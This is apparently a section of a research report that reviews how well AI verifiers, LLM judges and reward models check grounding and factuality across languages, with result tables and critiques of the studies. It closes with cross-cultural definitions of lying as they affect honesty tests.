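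Another remedy is to pool articles from several Wikipedias. *Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) translated articles from other Wikipedias into English and used them to check English biographies that people had already labelled. The error in the overall score was larger for Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic than for French, Spanish and German, and it shrank steadily as the articles got longer. Pooling the European articles, or all the non-English ones, brought the error close to zero. Pooling cannot help when a person's only article in any language is short, as with many local politicians.

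### Verifiers trained on human labels

Developers can also train a verifier for the comparison step. *SEAHORSE* fine-tuned mT5-XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, on human ratings in six languages. The model reads an article and a summary and predicts whether a rater would call the summary attributable. *SEAHORSE* then tested it on mFACE, a separate collection of human ratings of news summaries in 45 languages.

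On mFACE, a test collection in 45 languages, the *SEAHORSE* verifier had an AUROC of 0.81 for attribution. The same model trained on mFACE's own ratings had 0.82, so *SEAHORSE*'s ratings in six languages were almost as useful. A version trained on XNLI, the translated inference test, had 0.74. On the five languages that both collections share, the XNLI version was slightly better, with 0.82 against 0.79 for the *SEAHORSE* verifier. The advantage of training on human ratings of summaries therefore came from the other 40 languages.

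This is good evidence that the verifier's ability to rank summaries by how well their sources support them transfers across languages. It is weaker evidence that a finished check would transfer, because AUROC doesn't test the threshold the check would use to accept or reject a summary, and a single figure for 45 languages could be high even if the verifier fails in a few of them.

### Verifiers trained on labels from models

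More recent projects avoid the cost of human labels. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2025) presents STEMF, a method in which a language model produces the training data. The model summarises a how-to article, rewrites the article to contradict the original, and summarises the rewritten version. Sentences from the first summary count as supported by the original article, and sentences from the second as unsupported. The model then judges each sentence and explains its verdict. The researchers fine-tune it on the explanations that led to the expected label, and repeat the cycle several times.

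The test labels come from people. The English, French, German, Spanish and Hindi labels are the native labels of Cruz Blandón and colleagues. The Arabic items come from mFACE, and the Italian items are machine-translated from an English set. The figures are balanced accuracy in percent.

| Verifier | English | French | German | Spanish | Hindi | Arabic | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
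| MiniCheck 7B, trained in English | 79.1 | 66.1 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, before training | 76.3 | 72.1 | 67.9 | 73.8 | 69.1 | 72.8 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, after STEMF in English | 78.4 | 74.3 | 70.6 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 72.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, prompt only | 79.6 | 75.6 | 76.1 | 81.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 85.6 |

MiniCheck scores an average of 8 points lower on French, German, Spanish and Hindi than on English. The trained Gemma's average drop is under 3 points. Both learned the task from English examples, so English training data alone cannot explain MiniCheck's larger drop. A more likely reason is that the underlying models differ in how well they handle other languages. The texts also differ between languages. The Hindi items were probably easier, which may be why Gemma scores higher in Hindi than in English.

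Training on English gave the largest average improvement across languages, 7.8 points, compared with 6.2 for a mixture of seven languages and 4.4 for Hindi alone. The Hindi result doesn't show that labelled Hindi data is of little use, because the model had to write the Hindi training summaries itself, and a model that is weak in Hindi will produce poor examples. Alfano and colleagues found that including the test language in the training data was associated with better results only where the model already did well on a general knowledge test in that language.

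Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, used GPT-4o to label a much larger collection, PsiloQA, in 14 languages. GPT-4o wrote questions and reference answers from Wikipedia passages, 24 other models answered without seeing the passages, and GPT-4o marked the words that conflicted with the passage or the reference answer. Human annotators checked only 100 of the labelled answers, all in English. GPT-4o's marks overlapped with the annotators' combined marks by 71%, not far below the 77% overlap between individual annotators. This supports the English labels but doesn't show whether the labels in other languages, such as Basque, are accurate.

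The team trained mmBERT, a multilingual model with only 307 million parameters, to find the marked words. The table shows the overlap between its output and the labels, which is the number of characters marked in both as a percentage of those marked in either. The human labels come from Mu-SHROOM, the 14-language set described earlier.

| Language | GPT-4o labels, trained on all languages | Human labels, trained on all languages | Human labels, trained on this language only |
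|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 66.6 | 72.6 | 61.3 |
| Hindi | 61.2 | 71.7 | 62.9 |
| Persian | 76.6 | 69.0 | 49.6 |
| Arabic | 58.1 | 65.9 | 47.2 |
| Catalan | 67.0 | 65.1 | 52.4 |
| German | 55.0 | 64.1 | 38.4 |
| French | 56.4 | 59.5 | 53.5 |
| English | 70.7 | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| Finnish | 68.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 |
| Swedish | 66.2 | 49.5 | 33.6 |
| Basque | 50.3 | 48.2 | 38.1 |
| Spanish | 66.2 | 45.3 | 31.3 |
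| Czech | 48.8 | 42.1 | 31.4 |
| Chinese | 61.6 | 38.2 | 31.1 |

English ranks second of the 14 languages by GPT-4o's labels and eighth by human labels. The rank correlation between the two orders is only about 0.3, which could easily be chance with 14 languages. Mu-SHROOM has different questions, and its labels concern factuality more than grounding, so the orders need not match exactly. Still, a developer who used GPT-4o's labels to find the verifier's weak languages would worry about German and not Spanish, while the human labels suggest the opposite.

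Measured against human labels, training on all 14 languages beat training on a single language in 12 of 14 cases. Part of the reason is that the multilingual model had more data. It had nearly 64,000 training examples, while the German model had about 1,500. For English, which already had about 23,000 examples, adding the other languages made almost no difference.

*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) covers more languages with less checking. GPT-5 mini inserted errors into correct answers to questions about Wikipedia articles and recorded which words it had changed. The resulting data set, MultiWikiQHalluA, covers 215 languages, and the researchers trained verifiers for 30 European ones. They report scores for two, Danish and German. Both verifiers were right about 90% of the time when judging each token (roughly a word), on answers where GPT-5 mini had inserted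 the errors.

Thoresen and Smart then used verifiers of this kind to compare how often five models give unsupported answers. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the verifiers flagged 3% of English answers, 6% of German, 8% of Danish and 19% of Icelandic. The model may well be less reliable in Icelandic, but the verifier may also be worse. If the true rate were 3% in Icelandic too, wrongly flagging about one good answer in six would be enough to produce the 19%. Thoresen and Smart warn of false alarms in languages with few resources. Icelandic grammar could add to them, since the correct answers used in training appear word for word in the article, while a new answer may need the same noun with a different ending. Having native speakers label a few hundred Icelandic answers would show how many of the flagged ones are actually unsupported.

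### Does accuracy follow the amount of training text?

*Cross-Lingual Fact Verification* (Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that developers can predict a verifier's accuracy from how much text exists in a language. The researchers tested three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on X-Fact, a collection of claims in 25 languages from fact-checking websites, with evidence and seven possible labels from "true" to "false". The best model, a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, reached a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the labels) of about 0.31 in Indonesian and Polish. German scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.25 depending on the model and the training, and Spanish scores were similar. The highest score was 0.34, in Norwegian, although the training data contained no Norwegian.

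Shcharbakova and colleagues suggest that official support matters more than resources, because Qwen's developers list Indonesian and Polish as supported. But all three models also officially support German and Spanish, and scores in those languages were still poor. The labels could be part of the explanation, because each language's claims come from its own fact-checking sites, whose mix of verdicts differs, and macro-F1 gives a rare label as much weight as a common one. All the scores are low, so small differences between languages may not mean much.

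Some of the failures were formatting errors rather than mistakes in checking claims. The prompt asked for a label in English, but Mistral Nemo failed to give one for 20% of the test claims, often answering in the claim's own language. Qwen 2.5 failed for only 0.05%. A low score in Georgian or Tamil can therefore mean that the model did not follow the requested format.

Resources do matter at the low end. Bengali, Gujarati, Punjabi and Marathi all stayed below 0.13, and Singhal, Shao and colleagues (2024), who used 15 of the X-Fact languages, found significantly lower accuracy in low-resource languages when models judged the claims directly. The human-labelled mFACE summaries show a similar picture. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, tested Qwen3-235B, a large open model, on eight of the mFACE languages. These are its balanced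 accuracies with a plain prompt, and with an added module described below:

| Method | Spanish | French | Swahili | Thai | Burmese | Arabic | Hindi | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 77.9 | 74.3 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 70.2 | 69.7 | 68.0 | 54.7 |
| With module trained on English labels | 85.5 | 82.4 | 79.0 | 75.1 | 67.7 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 64.7 |

The model did better on Swahili than on Arabic or Hindi, even though Swahili has far less text online. On Amharic, it did barely better than guessing. The kind of text also matters, since the version with the module scored 70.0% on these Hindi summaries and 82.2% on the Hindi answers from Cruz Blandón and colleagues.

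### Original language, translation or training?

A developer with an English verifier and answers in Hindi can run the verifier on the Hindi text, translate everything into English first, or train a verifier on Hindi data.

Alfano and colleagues compared the first two options using four models and the human-labelled answers. Translating into English lowered balanced accuracy in 9 of 12 tests on German, Spanish and French, by about 2 points on average, and raised it in all four Hindi tests, also by about 2 points. Individual differences of this size could be noise, and the tests aren't independent because all four models were tested on the same answers. Still, the pattern is plausible, because translation always loses something and so helps only when the model handles the original language badly.

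Vu and colleagues found similar results. Translation helped GPT-3.5 and Mistral in Arabic and Bengali, and Gemini in Bengali, but it made GPT-4 less accurate on Gemini's biographies in all three languages.

Shafayat and colleagues are more optimistic about translation. They took English biographies with human labels, translated them into eight languages with GPT-4, and used a pipeline to translate them back with GPT-3.5 and check them in English. The pipeline's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.80 to 0.84, compared with 0.84 for the untranslated text. But fluent translations of English biographies are unusually easy to turn back into English, so biographies first written in a language such as Bengali would be a harder test.

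The largest reported benefit of translating claims into English is also the least convincing. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, reports that translation raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on Greek claims from 24.7% to 64.2%. These percentages appear to be the share of all claims that the model called "refuted", rightly or wrongly. The German figure is 70.5%, or 134 of 190 claims, although fact-checkers had refuted only 109 of them. By this measure, a model that always answered "refuted" would score 100%. Translation clearly made Llama reject many more Greek claims. Most of those claims were false, so some of the increase was probably a real improvement, but the figures don't show how much.

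Results vary most for training in the target language. STEMF, which uses training data written by the model itself, worked better with English data. Rykov and colleagues got their best results by training on several languages together. But Shcharbakova and colleagues cite earlier studies of Turkish and Chinese fact-checking in which training on native data clearly beat transfer from other languages. Fact-checking depends more on local knowledge than grounding does, which may explain part of the difference.

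*AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking test for African languages, gives another reason to train verifiers. Without training, most of the models it tests averaged about 33% accuracy on African languages, and giving them the evidence did not reliably help. A verifier that gives the same verdict with and without the source isn't checking grounding. Fine-tuning on a small multilingual data set raised one model's accuracy on health claims by 26% on average, and models fine-tuned with evidence did better than those fine-tuned without it.

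Sheth and colleagues offer a cheaper compromise that uses human labels only in English. Their judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 on a fixed list of English questions, and a small neural network trained on those labels turns the ratings into a verdict. On the mFACE summaries, this gained about 8 points in French and Spanish and 10 in Amharic, but only 2 in Hindi, and it lost 2.5 in Burmese. The researchers call the ratings "language-agnostic", but the uneven results don't really support that, and the same rating probably doesn't mean quite the same thing in Burmese as in French.

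On this evidence, checking in the original language is the sensible default when the model performs well in that language. Translation is worth trying for languages such as Bengali or Amharic. In either case, developers need human labels in the target language, even if only a few hundred, to tell which option works better and where to set the threshold.

### When the source is in another language

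The best sources for many questions asked in Bengali are in English, so a system may read an English page and answer in Bengali. The verifier then has to compare two texts that share almost no words, since even names are written in different scripts. A word-matching search such as BM25 will not find the English passage unless someone translates the claim first.

Bilingual people can check a claim in one language against a source in another, and their verdicts are often more accurate when they do. Vu and colleagues had native speakers check the same claims against both English Wikipedia and the Wikipedia in their own language. For Bengali, the English pages led to more accurate verdicts for every group of people, whether local or international, famous or obscure, although verdicts on local people remained less accurate than those on international ones. For Spanish and Arabic, the local Wikipedia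 was better for people famous in the region, and the English one was better for obscure international figures.

Much less is known about how well automatic verifiers work when the answer and its source are in different languages. The test sets of Alfano, Rykov, Thoresen and their colleagues pair each answer with a source in the same language, so a verifier that scores well on them may still fail with an English source and a Bengali answer. Shafayat and colleagues avoid the mixed comparison by translating the answer into English, but translation errors can then affect the check. They rejected Google Translate because it did not keep a person's gender consistent within a biography. A switch from "she" to "he" can make a correct claim seem to contradict the source.

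Researchers could measure the effect with existing data by taking human-labelled pairs in Hindi and translating only the source, only the answer, both or neither. If the verifier did worse with one side translated than with both, mixing languages would be causing errors beyond those caused by translation.

### How much of the gap remains?

For the strongest recent models, the gap between English and other languages on fact-checking seems small. *VeriTaS* (2026), a test built from claims with text, images and video, compares eight general models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen 3.5 noticeably struggled with non-English claims. Newer models have replaced several of these and are probably better. But the test measures factuality, so a model can do well by using its own knowledge or a good search, as GPT-4 did with the Bengali biographies.

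Small trained verifiers remain competitive for routine use. *Multilingual Fact-Checking at Scale*, which describes the fact-checking company Factiverse's system, compares them with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 and reports that fine-tuning gave strong, stable results across 28 languages.

The human-labelled results for grounding suggest that a capable multilingual model has a gap of about 2 or 3 points between English and the average of French, German, Spanish and Hindi. This is smaller than the 12-point difference between two kinds of Hindi text. The gap is still large for Amharic, where Qwen3-235B scored 23 points lower than in Spanish with a plain prompt and 21 points lower with the best method Sheth and colleagues tried. A stronger model may have narrowed this gap since, but confirming that would require Amharic labels from people who can read the source.

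## Does an AI judge give the same verdict when only the language changes?

When a verifier scores lower in Hindi than in English, the Hindi texts may have been harder. One way to rule this out is to show an AI judge the same question and answer in many languages and see whether its verdict changes. This test needs no native annotators because it only compares the judge's verdicts with each other.

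### Five judges and 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran this test on five parallel data sets covering 25 languages. The data sets contain questions about a passage (XQuAD), maths problems (MGSM), translations (WMT23), article summaries (WikiLingua) and dialogue replies (XDailyDialog). The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, a model built for multilingual use. They received an English prompt that named the item's language, and had to give a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" with a short justification. In a separate run, they gave a grade from 1 to 5.

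Every answer being judged was the data set's own reference answer, so the right verdict was always "correct" and the right grade was always 5. Fu and Liu measured consistency by treating each language as a separate rater and calculating Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among raters. For XQuAD, they treated a judge's verdicts in 11 languages like labels from 11 people on the same 1,191 items. They report an average kappa of about 0.3 and conclude that these models are not yet reliable for evaluating multilingual output.

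Their published results average somewhat lower, at 0.24 for verdicts and 0.17 for grades. GPT-4o alone averages 0.29. Agreement on grades is lower partly because Fleiss' kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5.

Neither a larger model nor multilingual training reliably improved consistency, but asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its kappa on XQuAD from 0.25 to 0.32. Verdicts in European languages matched the English ones best. Kappa with English was between 0.30 and 0.61 for Spanish and German on XQuAD, while it was 0.002 for Llama's verdicts on Telugu maths problems.

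### What a low kappa means when every answer is correct

Kappa drops when one label dominates, as in the earlier worked example, and here one label dominates by design. This also makes it possible to recover the raw agreement, because a judge's accuracy *a* is simply the share of items it called "correct":

baseline = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

agreement = baseline + kappa × (1 − baseline)

On XQuAD, GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 97.7% and a kappa of 0.14. The agreement expected by chance is 0.954, so GPT-3.5 gives the same verdict on a random item in two random languages about 96% of the time (0.954 + 0.14 × 0.046 ≈ 0.96). The same calculation gives about 80% for GPT-4o on MGSM, where its accuracy was 85.0% and its kappa was 0.24.

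The same figures also give the probability that a judge will reject an answer in one language if it rejected that answer in another. This probability is *q* + kappa × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of answers rejected.

| Judge and data set | Accuracy | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages | Rejection repeated in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, XQuAD | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% | 16% |
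| GPT-3.5, WikiLingua | 56.1% | 0.17 | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, XQuAD | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, MGSM | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80% | 35% |
| GPT-4o, WMT23 | 85.9% | 0.17 | 80% | 29% |
| GPT-4o, XDailyDialog | 79.9% | 0.37 | 80% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, WikiLingua | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% | 70% |

GPT-4o's kappa is three times as high on WikiLingua as on WMT23, but its agreement across languages is nearly the same on both. Across all 25 combinations of judge and data set, agreement averages 78% and ranges from 58% to 96%. Some judges are in fact inconsistent. GPT-3.5's agreement on summaries is 59%, only eight points above the chance baseline. XQuAD is the closest to a grounding check because the judge has to rely on the passage. Four of the five judges agreed with themselves on it 91% to 96% of the time, while Llama 3.3 did so 69% of the time.

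Even so, the low kappa means that when GPT-3.5 rejects a correct XQuAD answer in one language, it usually accepts the same answer in another, so few of its errors come from items that are hard in every language. This matters mainly to people who act on individual rejections, because most rejections of correct answers would disappear if the text were in another language. It matters little to a developer who only wants to know how often the judge is wrong.

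Some of the rejections may also have been justified. GPT-4o rejected a third of the reference summaries in WikiLingua, but human raters in *SEAHORSE* rejected almost half of the human-written references they checked for attribution. Fu and Liu likewise suspect that GPT-4o is strict rather than weak.

A more serious limitation is that the test can detect wrongful rejections but not wrongful approvals. A judge that approves everything in Telugu would score 100% in Telugu. For a grounding check, this is like measuring specificity but not sensitivity, and sensitivity matters more to anyone who relies on the check to catch unsupported statements.

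In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) fixed this by randomly pairing each item with a right or a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 judged 94.6% of items correctly on XStoryCloze, a test of story endings, and 82.8% on XCOPA, a test of cause and effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 92.5% and 85.5%. Two yes-or-no verdicts on the same item can differ only if one is wrong, so at 94.6% accuracy GPT-4.1 must give the same verdict in two languages at least 89% of the time. With labels split evenly, that implies a kappa of at least 0.78, but Fu and Lu report 0.29. Their kappas therefore can't have been computed on the same balanced items in every language, and the accuracy figures are safer to rely on.

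### Do judges agree with native speakers?

A judge can also give the same wrong verdict in every language. Detecting this requires people who speak those languages, and their verdicts also cover the bad answers that Fu and Liu left out.

Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, compared GPT-4 with three native annotators per text on over 7,300 texts in nine languages, including English, French, Czech and Japanese. They measured agreement with a weighted F1 score, where 1 means perfect agreement. In English, GPT-4 scored 0.97 against the annotators' majority, and the annotators scored 0.98 against one another. In Japanese, the scores were 0.78 and 0.91. GPT-4 gave most texts the top score, including many on which people disagreed or gave lower marks. Because most of the texts were good, a judge that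 always gave top marks would have agreed with people most of the time. Hada and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of GPT-4's agreement with people comes from its tendency to give top scores.

Their other test does not depend on the mix of good and bad texts. They shuffled a tenth of the words in each text and asked GPT-4 again whether it would sound right to a native speaker. For Chinese and Japanese texts written from a short prompt, GPT-4 never lowered its score. It probably failed to detect the damage, since random shuffling would damage a text in any language, though the researchers suggest that flexible word order might explain the result.

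*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to ten Indian languages, with about 90,000 ratings by native speakers. Native speakers wrote 20 original questions for each language, half of them about local culture, and up to 20 models per language answered them. Three people and GPT-4 then either chose the better of two answers or scored a single answer for language, task quality and hallucination.

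| Average kappa | Between people | Between people and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Scoring one answer | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Scoring one answer, cultural questions | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Scoring one answer, other questions | 0.49 | 0.37 |

GPT-4 came close to the human level when comparing two answers, but a grounding check usually requires judging one answer by itself. When GPT-4 judged single answers, it agreed with people least in Bengali and Odia. People agreed with one another about as well in those languages as in the rest, so poor annotation cannot explain the gap.

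Watts and colleagues also report that GPT-4 often failed to detect hallucinations when it scored answers one at a time, and that confident wording misled it. When people had marked both answers in a pair as hallucinated, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, while people did so 53% of the time and otherwise called a tie. Picking a winner isn't always a mistake, since one answer can be less wrong than the other. The annotators searched the web to check the answers, so these results concern factuality more than grounding.

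GPT-4 has long been superseded. The 2026 survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings ...* summarises some results for newer judges. It describes a 2025 shared task by Kocmi and colleagues, in which some of the largest judges ranked competing systems almost as people did but agreed only moderately with them on individual texts. When Sitaram and colleagues (2025) studied summaries, GPT-4o's kappa with human raters was 0.42 on whether a summary assumed someone's gender and only 0.03 on overall quality. Without the label counts, we can't tell how much of the 0.03 is real disagreement. On grounding, the Amharic result reported earlier, where Qwen3-235B barely beat guessing against human labels, suggests that newer judges are still unreliable in some languages.

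### Graders used in training

Developers also use graders to train models. A reward model scores candidate answers, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. If the grader is bad at Hindi, its mistakes affect how the chatbot learns to answer in Hindi.

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 graders in 23 languages on about 2,870 pairs of answers, one better than the other. Google Translate translated most of the items from an English test, and human reviewers helped remove those that translated badly. Some of the scores are shown below as percentages, where guessing gives 50. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemma 2 are general models that were given a prompt, and the other three were trained specifically on people's preferences.

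| Grader | Spanish | French | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi | Greek | Hebrew | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.7 | 85.2 | 83.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 82.4 | 81.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.6 | 77.5 | 75.3 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8 | 76.9 | 79.0 | 76.7 | 72.9 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 74.2 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | 75.4 | 74.4 | 72.0 | 70.4 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 70.3 | 64.4 |
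| Tülu 2 13B DPO | 72.1 | 72.2 | 69.3 | 63.7 | 59.4 | 63.5 | 59.8 | 57.5 |

Prompted models lost 3% on average compared with English, and specially trained graders lost more than 8%. Gemma 2 is smaller than Tülu 2 but much steadier, so size does not explain the difference. The weak languages also vary by grader. The Llama-based grader does worst in Hebrew, while the Qwen-based one does about as well in Hebrew as in Arabic. A developer who switches graders therefore has to test every language again.

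Part of the drop in scores from English comes from machine translation, and Gureja and colleagues found that better translations raised the scores. For this reason, *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) avoids translating a whole English test. Its main test covers 18 languages and includes conversations that people wrote and ranked in seven of them. Twelve graders averaged 68.9% on it.

*MM-Eval* also examines the scores themselves. Son and colleagues took the exercises in Belebele, the reading-comprehension test mentioned earlier, and made a bad version of each by mixing up passages, questions and answers from different exercises. A fair grader would give each version the same score in every language. In low-resource languages, however, graders scored the originals too low and the bad versions too high.

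Suppose a grader gives good exercises an average of 9 and bad ones 2 in English, but 6 and 4 in Swahili. The gap shrinks from 7 points to 2. Son and colleagues divide each language's gap by the largest one and average the results. Here that gives (1 + 2/7) / 2, or 0.64, where 1 would mean the gap is the same in every language. Good exercises still score higher on average in Swahili, but individual scores vary, so with such a small gap any threshold will reject many good exercises or pass many bad ones.

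This pattern also connects the earlier studies, because a judge that is worse at telling good answers from poor ones in a language it handles less well would make both of the errors they found. Fu and Liu could observe only good answers that judges marked down, while Hada, Watts and their colleagues found poor answers that GPT-4 marked up.

Both benchmarks date from 2024, and none of the graders above is newer. Zhang and colleagues measured 80.9% for Qwen3-4B on *MM-Eval*, already above the best of the original twelve (76.2%). The 80.9% average does not show how small the gap between good and bad scores still is in Swahili.

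### Votes, second thoughts and translation

If different judges make different mistakes, a majority vote should cancel some of them. Fu and Liu combined Llama, Qwen and Aya by majority vote and report more consistent verdicts across languages than the least consistent of the three gave alone. They present the vote as protection against choosing a poor judge. However, it was more consistent than the best of the three in only two of ten settings, so a team that has already tested its judges would usually do as well or better with the best one.

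Votes can also come from one judge reading several translations of the same item. When Fu and Lu tried this with Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy fell from 58.6% to 49.0% on XCOPA and from 67.0% to 50.4% on Wino-X, a test of pronouns. It rose by about one point on their other four test sets. Half the answers being judged were correct, so guessing would give 50%. Noisy votes alone would not normally lower accuracy that far, so bad translations or the handling of tied votes may have contributed.

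Their own method has the judge reconsider when its verdicts differ too much between languages. The judge translates the item into several randomly chosen languages, usually four, and gives a verdict and a reason in each. A program then computes the share of language pairs with the same verdict. If the share is too low, the judge receives all the verdicts and reasons and tries again, up to three times. The threshold is 0.8, so with four versions all the verdicts must match, because a single dissent lowers the share to 0.5.

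With Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average over the six sets. When the judge reconsidered only in the original language, accuracy rose by 1.4 points, so more than half of the improvement seems to come from using several languages. Stronger judges gained about as much. GPT-4.1 went from 82.8% to 85.4% on XCOPA, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 85.5% to 88.6%. The gains were larger in low- and medium-resource languages.

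Fu and Lu argue that disagreement between languages contains useful information, because the chance that at least one verdict is right rises quickly as languages are added. That argument is weak for yes-or-no questions, since at least one of four coin tosses would give the right answer 94% of the time. The improvement in accuracy is better evidence. Consistency is a poor goal in itself, because after the third round the verdicts kept becoming more alike across languages while accuracy fell.

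The simplest remedy is to translate everything into English and judge it there. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) did this for answers in eight languages about governments restricting rights. GPT-4.1 rated the English translations from 1 (the answer strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). To check the method, the researchers had another model, Gemma 3 27B, judge both the translations and the original texts. The two sets of ratings had similar distributions except in Zulu, where judging in English moved ratings towards endorsement and towards the extremes. Translation also damaged Zulu most. When the researchers translated their English scenarios into each language and back, the word overlap with the original was 0.58 for Zulu and at least 0.75 for the others.

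Individual verdicts can differ even when the distributions are similar, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The comparison also cannot show which version was right in Zulu, since no Zulu speakers rated the answers. Recognising whether an answer endorses a policy is easier than checking an answer against a source, where one mistranslated word can change the verdict. The results for grounding verifiers are a better guide to source checking. Translation helped there in Hindi and slightly hurt in European languages.

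### How often do researchers check their judges?

Of the 33 multilingual or low-resource papers that the survey examined, 23 report comparing their AI judge with human or reference labels in at least one language. Two checked only whether the judge agreed with itself, and eight report no check at all.

The count of 23 includes teams that checked only some of their languages. One team built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers without any check used judges in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. Ten of the 33 used only GPT models as judges, so a weakness of GPT in a given language would affect all of their results in that language.

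The survey ends with a checklist for authors and reviewers. Among other things, it asks:

- which languages the judge worked in, how well resourced they are, and in which of them the authors validated it
- whether people evaluated at least a sample in every language, and who those people were
- whether the authors give confidence estimates for each language
- whether they tried several judges, or a simpler metric that would do as well

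Authors could answer all of these questions well without revealing the failures described above, because the checklist omits the mix of labels and separate error rates on good and bad answers. For a grounding judge, authors should report sensitivity and specificity in each language at the threshold they use, which requires enough bad answers. With 100 unsupported statements per language, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, small enough to identify a judge that misses half of them.

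## Do tests of honesty mean the same thing in other languages?

An honesty check compares a statement with what the speaker believes, but how much weight people give belief when judging whether someone lied varies from place to place. Under the test by Ren and colleagues, a statement is a lie only if it contradicts what the model believes, so a model that gives the same wrong year every time is mistaken but not lying.

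### What people count as a lie

English speakers reason in much the same way. Coleman and Kay (1981), in *Prototype semantics*, split lying into three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They had people judge short stories that combined these elements in different ways, then compared stories that differed in exactly two of them. For example, one speaker might believe the statement is false but not intend to deceive, while the other intends to deceive but believes the statement is true. The speaker's belief that the statement was false mattered most, intent to deceive came second, and actual falsity came last. hellog (2016), a Japanese blog on the history of English that quotes this result, adds that speakers differ on where lying begins but largely agree on what a typical lie looks like.

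According to *On trying and lying* (Danziger, 2010), the Mopan Maya of Central America need only the least important of these elements, falsity, to call a statement a lie. They blame the speaker whether or not the speaker knew it was false. Traditional speakers do not accept a falsehood as a figure of speech even when both sides recognise that it is false. By this standard, a model that always gives the wrong year is lying, so a report that it "lied in 5% of cases" would badly mislead a Mopan reader.

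The Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea seem to differ from English speakers in the other direction. By default they speak in *biga sopa*, which Senft (2008), in *The case*, glosses as joking, lying or indirect speech, "speech which is not vouched for". A false statement made this way commits the speaker to much less than an English assertion would. One general reason for such differences, given by Sweetser (2012) in *The definition of lie*, is that the meaning of "lie" depends on a community's assumptions about how people exchange information.

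The evidence for these contrasts is uneven. Coleman and Kay used ratings of invented stories, while Danziger draws on ethnography, so the two studies don't place English and Mopan speakers on one scale. Giving both groups the same stories would not fully solve this, because the results might depend on the stories. Suppose a guest praises a bad dinner. Readers in one country may think the guest wants to deceive the host, while readers elsewhere may see a polite formula that fools nobody. Their ratings would differ even if they had the same concept of lying. Researchers can guard against this by also asking readers what the guest believed and intended, and by including stories written in each language. The objection is weaker for the Mopan case, where the speaker's beliefs are irrelevant.

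### Languages that mark how the speaker knows

In Turkish, "Bakan istifa etti" and "Bakan istifa etmiş" both mean that the minister resigned. The first presents the resignation as a fact the speaker vouches for, often from direct experience. The second signals that the speaker heard about it or worked it out from evidence. Linguists call this *evidential marking*. English speakers can add words such as "apparently" or "reportedly" for the same purpose, but a Turkish speaker using the simple past has to pick one of the two endings.

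A translator who renders both sentences as "The minister resigned" loses the difference between them. If a model's only source was a rumour, "etmiş" was suitably cautious, but a check run on the English version will be judging a flat assertion. Translating the second sentence as "The minister apparently resigned" can add too much doubt, since "apparently" may sound more doubtful than the Turkish ending does. A translator going from English to Turkish has to add information, because "The minister resigned" leaves open how the speaker knows. Choosing "etti" may make the claim stronger than the model's original.

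It isn't obvious which ending an honest language model should use. Turkish speakers use "etti" for established facts such as historical dates as well as for events they witnessed, so it may suit a model that has witnessed nothing. It's also unclear whether an answer counts as grounded when it uses one ending and its source uses the other. Turkish speakers could help settle both questions by labelling two versions of each answer, one with each ending.

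### A truthfulness test in five languages

The most widely used English test in this area is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. By this report's definitions, it measures factuality rather than honesty, because a model that repeats a misconception may have no more accurate belief to report. Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, had professionals translate TruthfulQA into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish.

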